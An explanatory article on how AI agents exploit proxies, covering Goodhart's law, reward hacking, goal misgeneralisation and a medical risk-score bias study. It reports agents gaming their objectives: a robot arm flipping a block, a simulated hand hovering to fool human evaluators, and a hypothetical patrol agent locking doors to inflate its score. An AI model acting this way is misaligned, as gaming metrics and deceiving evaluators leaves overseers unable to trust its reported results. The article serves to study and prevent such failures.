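# Proxy exploitation by AI agents: visible signals, hidden categories and Goodhart's law

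## What it means to use a signal in place of a category

Proxy exploitation occurs when an AI agent does well on a visible stand-in for its task but does badly at the task itself. Stand-ins are hard to avoid because some properties, such as whether a program is correct or whether a person in a corridor is a stranger, can't be seen at a glance. Designers therefore rely on something visible that usually accompanies the property they care about.

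In a hypothetical case, a patrol agent in a residential building must check rooms occupied by strangers and leave residents alone. It cannot see who is in a room, only whether the door is locked. Strangers lock their doors more often than residents do, so the agent checks the locked rooms. As a result, it wakes residents who lock their doors for privacy and misses strangers who forget to lock theirs.

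The *hidden category* is the property that the agent must act on but cannot observe directly, which in this example is being a stranger. A *signal* is an observable feature that correlates with the category, such as the locked door. The *target* is what the designer wants achieved, stated in terms of the hidden category, which here is to check strangers' rooms and no others. A *proxy* is a signal or score that someone uses in place of the target, such as "check locked rooms". The *base rate* is the share of all rooms, locked or unlocked, that strangers occupy.

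An imperfect proxy produces ordinary errors, which a designer may accept. The problem gets worse with *optimisation pressure*, which is how hard a training process, a search or the agent itself pushes to increase the proxy. The pressure is low when a patrol treats the lock as one clue among several, and high when a training process runs millions of rounds to maximise the number of locked rooms checked. *Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once people use it as a target.

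### How an agent comes by its rule

Many agents get their behaviour from reinforcement learning, a method in which a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts so as to collect more of it. Its rule for choosing actions is a *policy*, which gives a probability to each action in each state of the environment. In the standard formalism, which Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, also use, a run through states s and actions a has the *return*

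G = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

where R is the reward function and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training searches for a policy with the highest expected return. If R mentions locks and never mentions strangers, the best policy is a policy about locks. Karwowski and colleagues recommend thinking of the reward, in most practical cases, as a proxy for the true objective and not as its definition.

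A language model is a neural network that developers train to continue text and then tune with feedback. The tuning often uses reinforcement learning against a *reward model*, a second network trained on human judgements to predict which answers people prefer. The model becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools and runs it in a loop, in which it reads the task, then writes commands and receives their results until it stops. For a coding agent, the hidden category is something like "this program is correct", and the signal is a passing set of tests or a grader's approval. A proxy can enter during training, through the reward, and again during use, through the user's instructions, such as "make the tests pass".

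### Three places where a proxy can enter

When the patrol agent disturbs a resident behind a locked door, the cause may be the score the designer chose, the rule the agent learned, or someone in the building who tampered with the locks. An observer in the corridor would see the same behavior in each case, but the three problems need very different fixes.

Suppose the designer awards a point for every locked room checked. The agent then has no reason to skip the rooms of residents who lock their doors, and if it has a passkey, it can earn more points by locking unlocked rooms and checking those too. This is *specification gaming*: meeting the stated objective without achieving what its author intended. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the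 red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the red block over. A designer could easily forget one of the other conditions that a fuller specification would include: that the red block's top face be above its bottom face, and that its bottom face line up with the top of the blue block.

*Reward hacking* is specification gaming in which the stated objective is a reward or a score. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* uses the term for such failures in reinforcement learning. But writers use the term loosely. Karwowski and colleagues apply it to the examples that Krakovna's team collected and called "specification gaming".

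A reward learned from people, instead of written by hand, can still differ from the intended goal. Krakovna and colleagues cite an experiment in which human evaluators judged by camera whether a simulated hand had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. Krakovna and colleagues also point out that a reward exists physically, as a file on a computer or a preference in someone's head, so an agent might alter the reward itself, which they call reward tampering.

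Whether a surprising solution counts as gaming depends on what the designer wanted. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped block at one end of a spectrum and move 37, AlphaGo's unexpected and pivotal play against the Go champion Lee Sedol, at the other. They concede that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds apart. Designers therefore have a good reason to write down the target in terms of the hidden category before training starts, so that they have a standard for judging the solution.

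Now suppose the score is right. After each round, a supervisor who knows every resident awards points for checking strangers' rooms and deducts points for disturbing residents. But in the building where the agent trained, every stranger locked the door and no resident did, so an agent that checks locked rooms earns the same score there as one that checks strangers' rooms. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general case, in which two settings of a network's parameters both perform well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which setting training produces depends on the learning method's built-in leanings and on chance. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent whose training reward was correct competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations.

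In Shah and colleagues' running example, an agent earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, alongside a bot that already visited them in that order. The agent learned to follow the bot. When the researchers substituted a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe its past reward. It still steered well around the obstacles. In a separate test, the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map. They do not count this second failure as goal misgeneralisation, because the agent had also lost its competence.

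Their definition also requires the agent to be capable of the intended task in the new setting. The agent in the bare patrol case fails this condition because it sees only locks and cannot tell a stranger from a resident who locks up. Its mistakes come from missing information. If the agent could knock and ask who is there but still went by the lock, it would have learned the wrong rule. A *decorrelation test* can expose this. The tester presents cases where the signal and the category disagree, such as a resident behind a locked door and a stranger behind an open one, and watches which the agent follows.

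Goal misgeneralisation can occur without a reward. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which the computer asked for the values of two unknown variables and then worked out a sum. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before answering. The samples fitted both the intended rule, to ask for whatever is missing, and the rule "ask at least one question first" equally well.

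So far nobody has interfered with the locks. But a stranger who has worked out how the patrol operates can leave the door open, and a prankster who locks every door on the corridor can send the agent into every resident's room. This is strategic manipulation, and it can happen even though the score and the learned rule may both have suited the building as it was. *Strategic classification* is the related problem of classifying people or agents who can change their visible features in response to the rule. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms and call this one adversarial. They define it by an agent whose goals differ from those of whoever relies on the metric.

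Whether a case counts as gaming or manipulation depends on whose rule we examine. In colonial Hanoi, the French government fought a plague of rats by paying a reward for each rat tail (University of Bonn, 2023). Soon tailless rats appeared in the city, presumably left alive to breed, and some people set up rat farms. The rat catchers gamed a bad specification if we treat them as the agents, but if the agent is the official counting tails, other people manipulated what the official saw.

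When an AI agent fails, its score for that episode is often the quickest clue to the cause. A high score for a bad outcome suggests that the scoring is at fault, as when the agent that flipped the Lego block earned its reward. A low score, like that of the sphere-following agent, which lost points throughout, suggests that the scoring was sound and that the agent either learned the wrong rule or lacked the information to do better. If the signal was correlated with the category during training but no longer is, the designer should ask who could have changed the signal, though a new building where people have different habits would produce the same pattern. More than one of these faults can be present at once.

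"Exploitation" here describes behaviour and does not imply that the agent knows it is missing the target. Shah and colleagues treat a task as a system's goal if an observer can view the system's behaviour as solving that task well, and they state that this definition requires no internal representation of a goal and no "desire" to pursue it. The hand that hovered before the camera did not need a concept of a camera or an evaluator, because training would favour any movement that earned approval. Whether some language-model agents do recognise that they are cheating is a separate empirical question.

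### Goodhart, Campbell and Kerr

Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart. A bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia identifies the first reference to the law as a paper he presented at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The bank published the revised conference papers in 1976. Goodhart wrote the paper while he was an adviser at the Bank of England, according to Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement Charles Goodhart*. It was about British monetary policy after 1971, when the authorities adopted a new approach. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, Goodhart (1984) called the operation of that approach "troublesome and at times unhappy".

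Goodhart later told the story in an encyclopaedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018). Central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so they targeted a monetary aggregate, a measure of the money supply. Each country chose the aggregate that had shown the most stable relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust would explain some of the breakdowns, but Goodhart noticed that they seemed worst for the aggregates the banks had targeted. He concluded that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

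Goodhart meant his law as a humorous, throwaway line, and he says it rested on limited empirical observation and no deeper analysis. The evidence was thin. A monetary aggregate that a central bank picks for its excellent record probably owes some of that record to luck, and part of its later decline could have occurred because that luck did not last.

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper about audit in British universities. Goodhart was writing about a relationship between two quantities, where a central bank tried to control one in order to move the other. Strathern's sentence mentions only the measure. It also omits Goodhart's "tend to", and with it the idea that pressure comes in degrees. Read literally, it implies that every proxy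 fails as soon as anyone adopts it. Under Goodhart's version, a designer can still investigate how strong the regularity is and how much pressure it can take.

Machine-learning researchers often treat the two wordings of Goodhart's law as equivalent. Karwowski and colleagues quote both but make the graded prediction that optimising a proxy should improve the true objective at first and harm it only past some point.

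Goodhart's entry adds that the authorities who set a target also want to show success, and may hold back from intervening when they notice someone manipulating the numbers. A team that reports its agent's score to its own managers is in much the same position.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social statistics, before Goodhart did according to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020). In the version that Manheim and Garrabrant quote, the more people rely on a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more it is exposed to "corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to distort the social process it is meant to track. Campbell goes further than Goodhart here by warning of damage to the social process as well as to the measurement. One of his examples was a schooling experiment in Texarkana that paid outside contractors according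 to pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to specific test items and, when caught, argued that a higher score on that test was the agreed goal. Campbell thought that such tests might well be valuable indicators under normal teaching, but that they lost their value when the scores became the goal.

*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995, an updated reprint of a 1975 article) describes an insurer that wanted to pay surgical claims accurately and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Underpaid customers complained, but overpaid ones mostly kept quiet. Staff often could not tell which of two procedures a surgeon had performed, and writing to ask would have lowered the percentage of claims paid within two days, which was another standard. New employees soon learned the house rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!"

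One cause Kerr gives is an overemphasis on highly visible behaviour. Universities hope for good teaching but reward publications, which are easier to demonstrate. Another is hypocrisy. The people setting the reward may be getting exactly what they wanted, despite having said they wanted something else.

The monetary relationships used by Goodhart's central banks had held for years before they failed, whereas the complaint count at Kerr's insurer missed most overpayments from the day the firm adopted it. This difference matters when choosing a signal, because the insurer could have found the flaw before any employee responded to the incentive by comparing complaints with a sample of correctly assessed claims.

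## Measuring how well a signal tracks the category

The comparison that would have exposed the flaw at Kerr's insurer takes five steps, ideally completed before any agent acts on the signal. The designer defines the category, draws a sample, runs an expensive check on it, tabulates the signal against the category, and decides how much weight to give each kind of error.

The definition has to be precise enough for the expensive check to settle any case. "Stranger" is too vague, because it is unclear whether a resident's overnight guest or a tenant whose lease ended last week would count. Suppose the designer defines a stranger as anyone who is neither on the tenant register nor signed in as a guest. A guard can then settle the case for any room by knocking, asking for identification and looking up the name. Checking every room every night would cost too much, but the designer needs the check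 only for the sample. For a coding agent, the expensive check might be an engineer's line-by-line review of the program against a written specification.

The designer must draw the sample at random from all the rooms. The patrol's own records cover only locked rooms, so a sample taken from them would miss the strangers behind unlocked doors. The guards should also note whether each door is locked before they knock, since the occupant will unlock it to answer.

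### The locked-door table

Suppose the guards check all 1,000 rooms in a building and find strangers in 100 of them, a base rate of 10%. The strangers lock 90% of their doors, and the residents lock 20% of theirs.

| | Stranger | Resident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Unlocked | 10 | 720 | 730 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The chance of finding a stranger is 33% behind a locked door (90 in 270) and 1.4% behind an unlocked one (10 in 730). A small sample would give a poor estimate of the rate for unlocked doors. If the guards checked 100 rooms at random, they would find on average only one stranger behind an unlocked door, and about a third of the time they would find none there.

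It is easy to confuse the 90% with the 33%. The 90% is the chance that a stranger's door is locked, while the patrol needs the chance that a locked door hides a stranger. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, dealt with this problem in psychological testing. They observed that their colleagues tended to treat the two kinds of probability as equal, according to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, which points out that doing so amounts to ignoring the base rate. Bayes' theorem puts the base rate back in:

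P(stranger | locked) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.27 ≈ 33%

The vertical bar means "given". The 0.1 and the second 0.9 are the shares of strangers and residents in the building, and the answer depends on them. If only 1% of rooms held strangers, and strangers and residents each locked their doors as often as before, the chance of a stranger behind a locked door would fall to about 4%. A designer who moves the agent to a new building therefore has to measure the base rate again, even if strangers there behave the same way.

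### Why accuracy and correlation mislead

The rule "locked means stranger" is right in 81% of rooms (90 strangers and 720 residents), while the rule "nobody is a stranger" is right in 90%. A designer who judged the rules by accuracy alone would therefore choose the second, ignore the locks and cancel the patrol.

Yet the lock is informative. Guards with time for 270 checks should expect to find 27 strangers if they choose rooms at random, but they find 90 if they choose the locked rooms.

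Accuracy hides this because it counts every error equally. The locked-door rule makes 190 errors, of which 180 are disturbed residents and 10 are missed strangers. The rule that nobody is a stranger makes only 100 errors, but all of them are missed strangers. Let d be the harm of disturbing a resident and m the harm of missing a stranger. Leaving aside the guards' time, the total harm is 100m for checking nobody, 10m + 180d for checking the locked rooms, and 900d for checking every room. Checking the locked rooms does the least harm when m is between 2 and 72 times d. If missing a stranger is ten times as bad as disturbing a resident, the totals are 1,000d, 280d and 900d.

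The designer has to supply that ratio, because it is a judgement about what matters in the building and sampling can't reveal it. The ratio also determines whether the signal is worth having. If m is 100 times d, the patrol should check every room whether or not the door is locked, and a more informative lock would help only if it made some rooms safe enough to skip. HealthDay's *Small Clinical Benefit Seen for Race-Aware Over Unaware Risk Predictions* (2024) describes a similar gap in medicine, where risk models that took race into account improved net benefit, a measure of how good the resulting decisions are, less than their better predictions might suggest.

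One defect of correlation is that it depends on how common strangers are. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation between a locked door and a stranger is 0.47 in this building. With the same locking habits, it would be 0.70 if half the rooms held strangers and 0.17 if 1% did, so a designer can't treat it as a fixed property of the lock.

The correlation also doesn't show which errors the agent will make. Suppose a suitcase stands outside 36 of the rooms, and 30 of those rooms hold strangers. The correlation between suitcases and strangers is 0.47, the same as for locks. But a patrol that followed suitcases would find 30 strangers and disturb 6 residents, while one that followed locks would find 90 strangers and disturb 180 residents. Which patrol is better again depends on m and d. It is therefore better to report the full table of four counts than any single number computed from it.

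### Cost of care in place of illness

Hospitals face a problem like the patrol's. Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to pick the patients who would benefit most. Nobody can observe that benefit in advance, so the health systems assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. The software then predicts the cost of each patient's care rather than their needs.

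*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product of this kind. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. Unlike most outsiders, the researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its outputs, the quantity it was built to predict and data on what later happened to the patients.

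Their sample covered all primary care patients in certain insurance contracts at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. It included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The algorithm used each patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score qualified for the programme automatically. The software prompted a doctor to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

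For the labor-intensive check, the researchers linked the scores to medical records. They counted each patient's active chronic conditions and looked at laboratory results and vital signs, such as blood sugar and blood pressure. They acknowledge that health has no single precise measure, so they used several imperfect ones.

At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. But the algorithm was designed to predict cost, and it did so fairly. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059. Testing the software only against cost would therefore have missed the difference in health.

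The two results fit together because, among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. The researchers point to barriers such as transport and work, and to differences in trust and in how doctors treat Black patients. Kusner and Loftus (2020) note in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* that treatment people cannot get is, by definition, cheaper. Cost rises with both illness and access to care, and the software could not separate the two.

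Obermeyer and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the effect on admissions. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill, using the number of chronic conditions as the measure of need. In the simulation, the Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%, a change no hospital has seen in practice.

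For a more direct test, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. They used two-thirds of the data for training and the rest for testing. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile. "Avoidable cost" here means the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| What the model predicted | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
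|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The first two columns vary by only a few percentage points across the three choices, so a developer could have defended any of them on ordinary measures of performance. In the last column, however, the highest figure is nearly double the lowest. This gives designers a reason to tabulate the signal against the category separately for each group in which the link might differ. A single table for all patients would have hidden the problem by averaging across groups.

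The doctors who made the final decisions corrected little of it. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Among patients with similar scores, random selection would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At equal risk scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the model's inputs and training process but had it predict an index that combined health with cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This improved the scores, but the paper does not report any effect on anyone's health. The manufacturer and the researchers agreed to keep working on a version for general use.

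On 25 October 2019 New York's financial services superintendent and its health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth Group about the software, Impact Pro. They told the company to show that the software was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. In a passage that the AI Incident Database reproduces, they objected that relying on past spending favoured White patients, who had had greater access to care. A later federal rule, which JD Supra's *HHS Issues Final Rule to Expand Discrimination Prohibition in Health Care Services* summarises, required health providers to take steps to identify and mitigate discrimination when using AI and other decision-support tools.

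### Whether proxies are themselves the fault

The developers could have used a different stand-in for health, such as the number of chronic conditions. Predicting that number brought more Black patients into the highest-risk group. Obermeyer and colleagues blame the choice of label, and they think developers can fix such choices with enough knowledge of the field.

An agent that cannot see the category must still decide how to act. If a patrol ignores the locks and has no other signal, it can check every room, check none, or choose at random. When m is ten times d, checking every room gives a loss of 900 units, checking none gives 1,000, and choosing at random falls between the two. Checking only the locked rooms gives a loss of 280. On these numbers, using the proxy is the rational choice, even though two out of three locked rooms hold a resident.

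The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen worries about how a metric changes the people who adopt it, which this arithmetic leaves out. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes friends who skipped the opera on a long European holiday because it would not give them enough steps on their Fitbits. Nguyen doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than art. Nguyen defines *value capture* as what happens when someone with rich or still-forming values meets a simplified, often numerical version of them and lets that version dominate their reasoning without adapting it.

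Institutions are susceptible too. Nguyen cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry on the Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries by quality of life. The committee behind the index published a long report warning that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and competed for rank, although a higher rank brought no concrete reward.

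Nguyen argues that the harm comes mainly from poor fit. People normally adjust their values as they find out what living by them is like. Institutions design metrics that many people can count and compare, and someone who adopts such a metric unchanged gives up that adjustment. Nguyen does not claim that this is always wrong, since a ready-made goal can be efficient and motivating. Nguyen also exempts the controlled use of proxies, in which a person picks a simple target, checks after a few months whether it serves the richer goal, and drops it if it doesn't.

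That exemption matters for AI agents because an agent trained only to maximise the number of locked rooms it checks has no richer goal against which to review the proxy. The people who run it have to do the reviewing, and they can fail through what Nguyen calls application capture. For example, a building manager may continue to say, sincerely, that the patrol exists to find strangers, while judging each night's work by the number of locked rooms checked.

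In *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*), Neth agrees with Nguyen that something goes wrong in these cases but finds it unclear what. Every proxy leaves something out by definition, and proxies have advantages when the true value is too complicated to measure. So Neth asks under what conditions maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes.

Neth starts from a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020. A state of the world is a list of n features, each with a lowest possible value. True utility depends on all n features, but the proxy depends on only some of them. Every feature uses limited resources. In this model, maximising the proxy drives every feature it omits to its lowest value. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it a little and spend the freed resources on a feature that the proxy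 counts. The proxy would then rise, so it could not have been at its maximum.

Whether this does harm depends on the starting point, as one of Neth's examples shows. Suppose the value of a world is its happiness x plus its beauty y, neither of which can be negative, and resources allow any combination with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best world has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An optimiser that maximises only happiness ends with about 4.25 of it and no beauty. That is a loss if the world started with 3 of each (a total of 6), but a small gain if it started with 2 of each (a total of 4).

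Neth therefore adds a condition called *Actual Balance*. It requires that some feature the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and that any feasible world in which that feature fell to its minimum would be worse than the present one. Under this condition, maximising a fixed proxy eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell relied on a different condition, which Neth rejects partly because it rules out any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get.

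The result largely supports Nguyen, and Neth presents it as a decision-theoretic vindication of the idea that value capture is often bad. But the result depends heavily on Actual Balance, which comes close to assuming that neglecting the omitted feature is disastrous. A designer would have to show that this is true in their own case. The model also has no opponents, and it describes where optimisation ends up but not how soon. Neth accepts that using a proxy may be fine "if you don't optimize too hard". This is compatible with the argument from necessity, because a patrol can use locks as a guide without putting all its resources into checking more locked rooms.

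Under another of Neth's rules, an agent should stop relying on the proxy if finding and pursuing the true goal would use up no more utility than maximising the proxy would lose. In the example, that loss is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. The same reasoning applies to better information for the patrol. When m is ten times d, following the locks produces 280 units of error a night, so a system that identified every stranger correctly would be worth up to 280 units a night to the building.

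## How optimisation breaks the link between signal and category

The locked-door table describes a building where people lock their doors for their own reasons. It becomes a poor guide once a training process or an agent pushes for more locked doors, or selects only the most extreme cases. Manheim and Garrabrant name four variants of Goodhart's law (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial), and several can operate at once.

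### The variants

The *regressional* variant can arise from noise alone. Suppose a coding agent writes 1,000 versions of a program and a grader scores each one. Each score M is the version's true quality G plus an independent error, and both quality and error follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If the designer keeps the version with the highest score, that score will be about 4.6 on average, but the version's true quality will be only about 2.3.

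The score has variance 2, because it adds two independent quantities with variance 1, and so its standard deviation is about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 normal draws lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and 3.24 × 1.41 is about 4.6. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average each supplies half of the winner's score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal errors:

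E[G | M = m] = E[G] + (m − E[M]) × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error))

With 10,000 versions, the winner's average score rises to 5.4 and its quality to 2.7. The score overstates quality by more as the number of versions grows, but choosing from more versions still produces a better program. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable with any inexact measure. A designer who knows the two variances can still correct for it, here by halving the score.

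The *extremal* variant occurs when a relation that holds in ordinary cases fails in extreme ones. This sometimes happens because the designer has fitted too simple a rule. A straight line can match a curve closely over the range in the sample, but selecting for high scores then favours cases outside that range, where the line and the curve diverge. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better, which may go on giving higher scores to longer answers without limit. They saw trained models produce very long answers where a short one would have been preferable.

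In other cases the relationship between signal and category changes at extreme values of the signal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind speed, which varies with height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer. For the patrol, extra bolts on a bedroom door might be evidence of a stranger, but the most heavily bolted door in the building is probably the boiler room's. The designer would not discover this from a random sample of bedrooms.

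In the *causal* variant, the agent changes the signal instead of choosing among existing cases. Suppose the building manager pays the patrol agent for each locked door it reports, and the agent has a passkey. It locks the other 730 doors, and its reports rise from 270 to 1,000. The share of reported rooms that hold strangers falls from 33% to the base rate of 10%, so a locked door no longer helps the guards find strangers. If the guards follow the reports, they will knock on every door. When m is ten times d, this raises the harm from 280d to 900d.

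The table was correct about doors that occupants had locked themselves, but it did not apply to doors the agent had locked, because locking a door does not make the person behind it a stranger. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation and compare it to a teacher who changes pupils' grades. In one of their subtler cases, a planner uses an accurate model of wind speeds to site many windmills, which may then slow the wind enough to make the model wrong. Before training, a designer can list the actions that would raise the signal and check whether each would also change the category.

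How the *adversarial* variant unfolds depends on what the opponent knows and can change.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

A cautious designer might look for a proxy that is safe however hard an agent optimises it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy as *unhackable* if increasing its expected return can never reduce the expected true return. A proxy is hackable if one of the agent's available policies does better than another on the proxy but worse on the true reward.

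The patrol example shows how much depends on the available policies. Here the proxy is the number of locked rooms checked, and m is again ten times d.

| Policy | Locked rooms checked | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Check no rooms | 0 | 1,000d |
| Check the locked rooms | 270 | 280d |
| Check every room | 270 | 900d |
| Toss a coin each night between the first two | 135 on average | 640d on average |
| Lock every door, then check every room | 1,000 | 900d |

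If the agent can use only the first three policies, the proxy is unhackable, because any policy that has a higher count than another also does less harm. It is still a poor guide, since it doesn't distinguish checking the locked rooms from checking every room. Allowing the coin toss makes the proxy hackable, because switching from the coin toss to checking every room doubles the count and raises the harm from 640d to 900d. The passkey makes this worse by adding a policy that scores 1,000.

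The coin toss is a simple stochastic policy, meaning one that chooses at random with set probabilities. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every stochastic policy is available, a proxy that does not score all policies the same is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does. Less trivial unhackable pairs of proxy and true reward always exist if the agent is limited to deterministic policies or to a finite list. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition "particularly strict", because a proxy fails it by reversing the true ranking of a single pair of policies, even if training would never move from one to the other. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee of safety, but it does not imply that any particular training run will go wrong.

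### How training turns away from the target

Karwowski and colleagues explain geometrically how a training run goes wrong. A policy's *occupancy measure* lists how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. This list is a point in a space with one axis for each pair of state and action. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, with the deterministic policies at its corners. A policy's expected return is the sum of each frequency times the reward for that action in that state, so every reward function corresponds to a direction in the space. Training moves the policy's point as far as possible in the proxy's direction.

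Suppose the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction differ by less than 90 degrees. If training starts inside the solid, it raises both rewards at first. When the path hits a face, it continues along that face in whichever direction still raises the proxy fastest, which may lower the true reward. Each new face forces another turn, after which the true reward may fall. The proxy also climbs less and less steeply, so the path can more easily lower the true reward.

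Karwowski and colleagues measured how often this happens in small simulated environments, including grids, a grid with a cliff, and randomly generated ones. In each run they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then blended them into ten proxies at different distances from the true reward. In 19.3% of 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation pressure increased. They call the effect "common (albeit not universal)". The percentage depends on how they sampled the environments and proxies, so it doesn't estimate how often rewards written by people will fail.

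The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop. The designer supplies θ, the largest angle that could plausibly separate the proxy from the true reward. Training stops at the first step where

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ × L

Here L is the fastest rate at which the proxy could rise in any direction open to a policy. If θ is 30 degrees, sin θ is 0.5, so training stops once the proxy rises at less than half of L. Until then, no true reward within 30 degrees of the proxy can be falling.

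In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because it protects against the worst true reward within the angle θ, and the actual one is usually less adverse. If the designer sets θ too low, the guarantee no longer holds. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward, which again requires the expensive check on a sample.

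### Rare, very large errors

Selecting the best of many programs was fairly harmless in the earlier example because normal errors are almost never huge. Suppose instead that one program in 1,000 triggers a fault in the grader, which awards it 100 points regardless of its quality.

| Versions written | Average quality of the winner, normal errors only | Average quality of the winner, with the fault |
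|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

Among 1,000 versions, there is a 63% chance that at least one triggers the fault, and any version that triggers it wins. Among 10,000, at least one is nearly certain to trigger it. As the number of versions grows, the winner's quality therefore rises at first, then falls to that of a version picked at random, because the fault is unrelated to quality.

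The fault is a rough model of a *heavy-tailed* error, whose chance of exceeding a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the size grows. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies a measure that equals the goal plus an independent error. It calls Goodhart's law *weak* when further selection on the measure becomes useless and *strong* when it becomes harmful. Which applies depends on the tails. In the table, a power law is a heavy-tailed distribution in which the chance of exceeding x shrinks like a power of x.

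| Goal | Error | What happens as selection gets harder |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The measure stays informative among top cases for a very long time |
| Bounded | Exponential | The goal rises, then levels off |
| Bounded | Power law | The goal rises, then falls back to its unselected average |
| Power law, heavier tail than the error | Power law | The measure becomes an almost perfect guide |
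| Power law, lighter tail than the error | Power law | Goal and measure become negatively correlated among top cases |

The harm in the third case arises because, under a power law, the higher the threshold an error has passed, the further beyond it the error is likely to be. A poor candidate needs a larger error than a good one to reach the qualifying score, so if it qualifies, it tends to exceed that score by more. Among the candidates that qualify, the worst therefore tend to score highest.

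El-Mhamdi and Hoang turn this into a rule of thumb for bounded goals with power-law errors. A correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal would justify selecting the top 49% of candidates but no smaller share, and selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The limit also depends on how the errors are distributed, so a designer can't work it out from the correlation alone. With a correlation of 0.995, their formulas put the limit at about the top 10% for power-law errors and beyond the top one in a billion billion for normal errors.

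Many developers try to contain such errors by penalising a language model for drifting away from its original behaviour. They usually measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

where P(x) is the chance that the trained model produces output x and Q(x) the chance that the original did. The KL divergence is zero when the two models behave identically.

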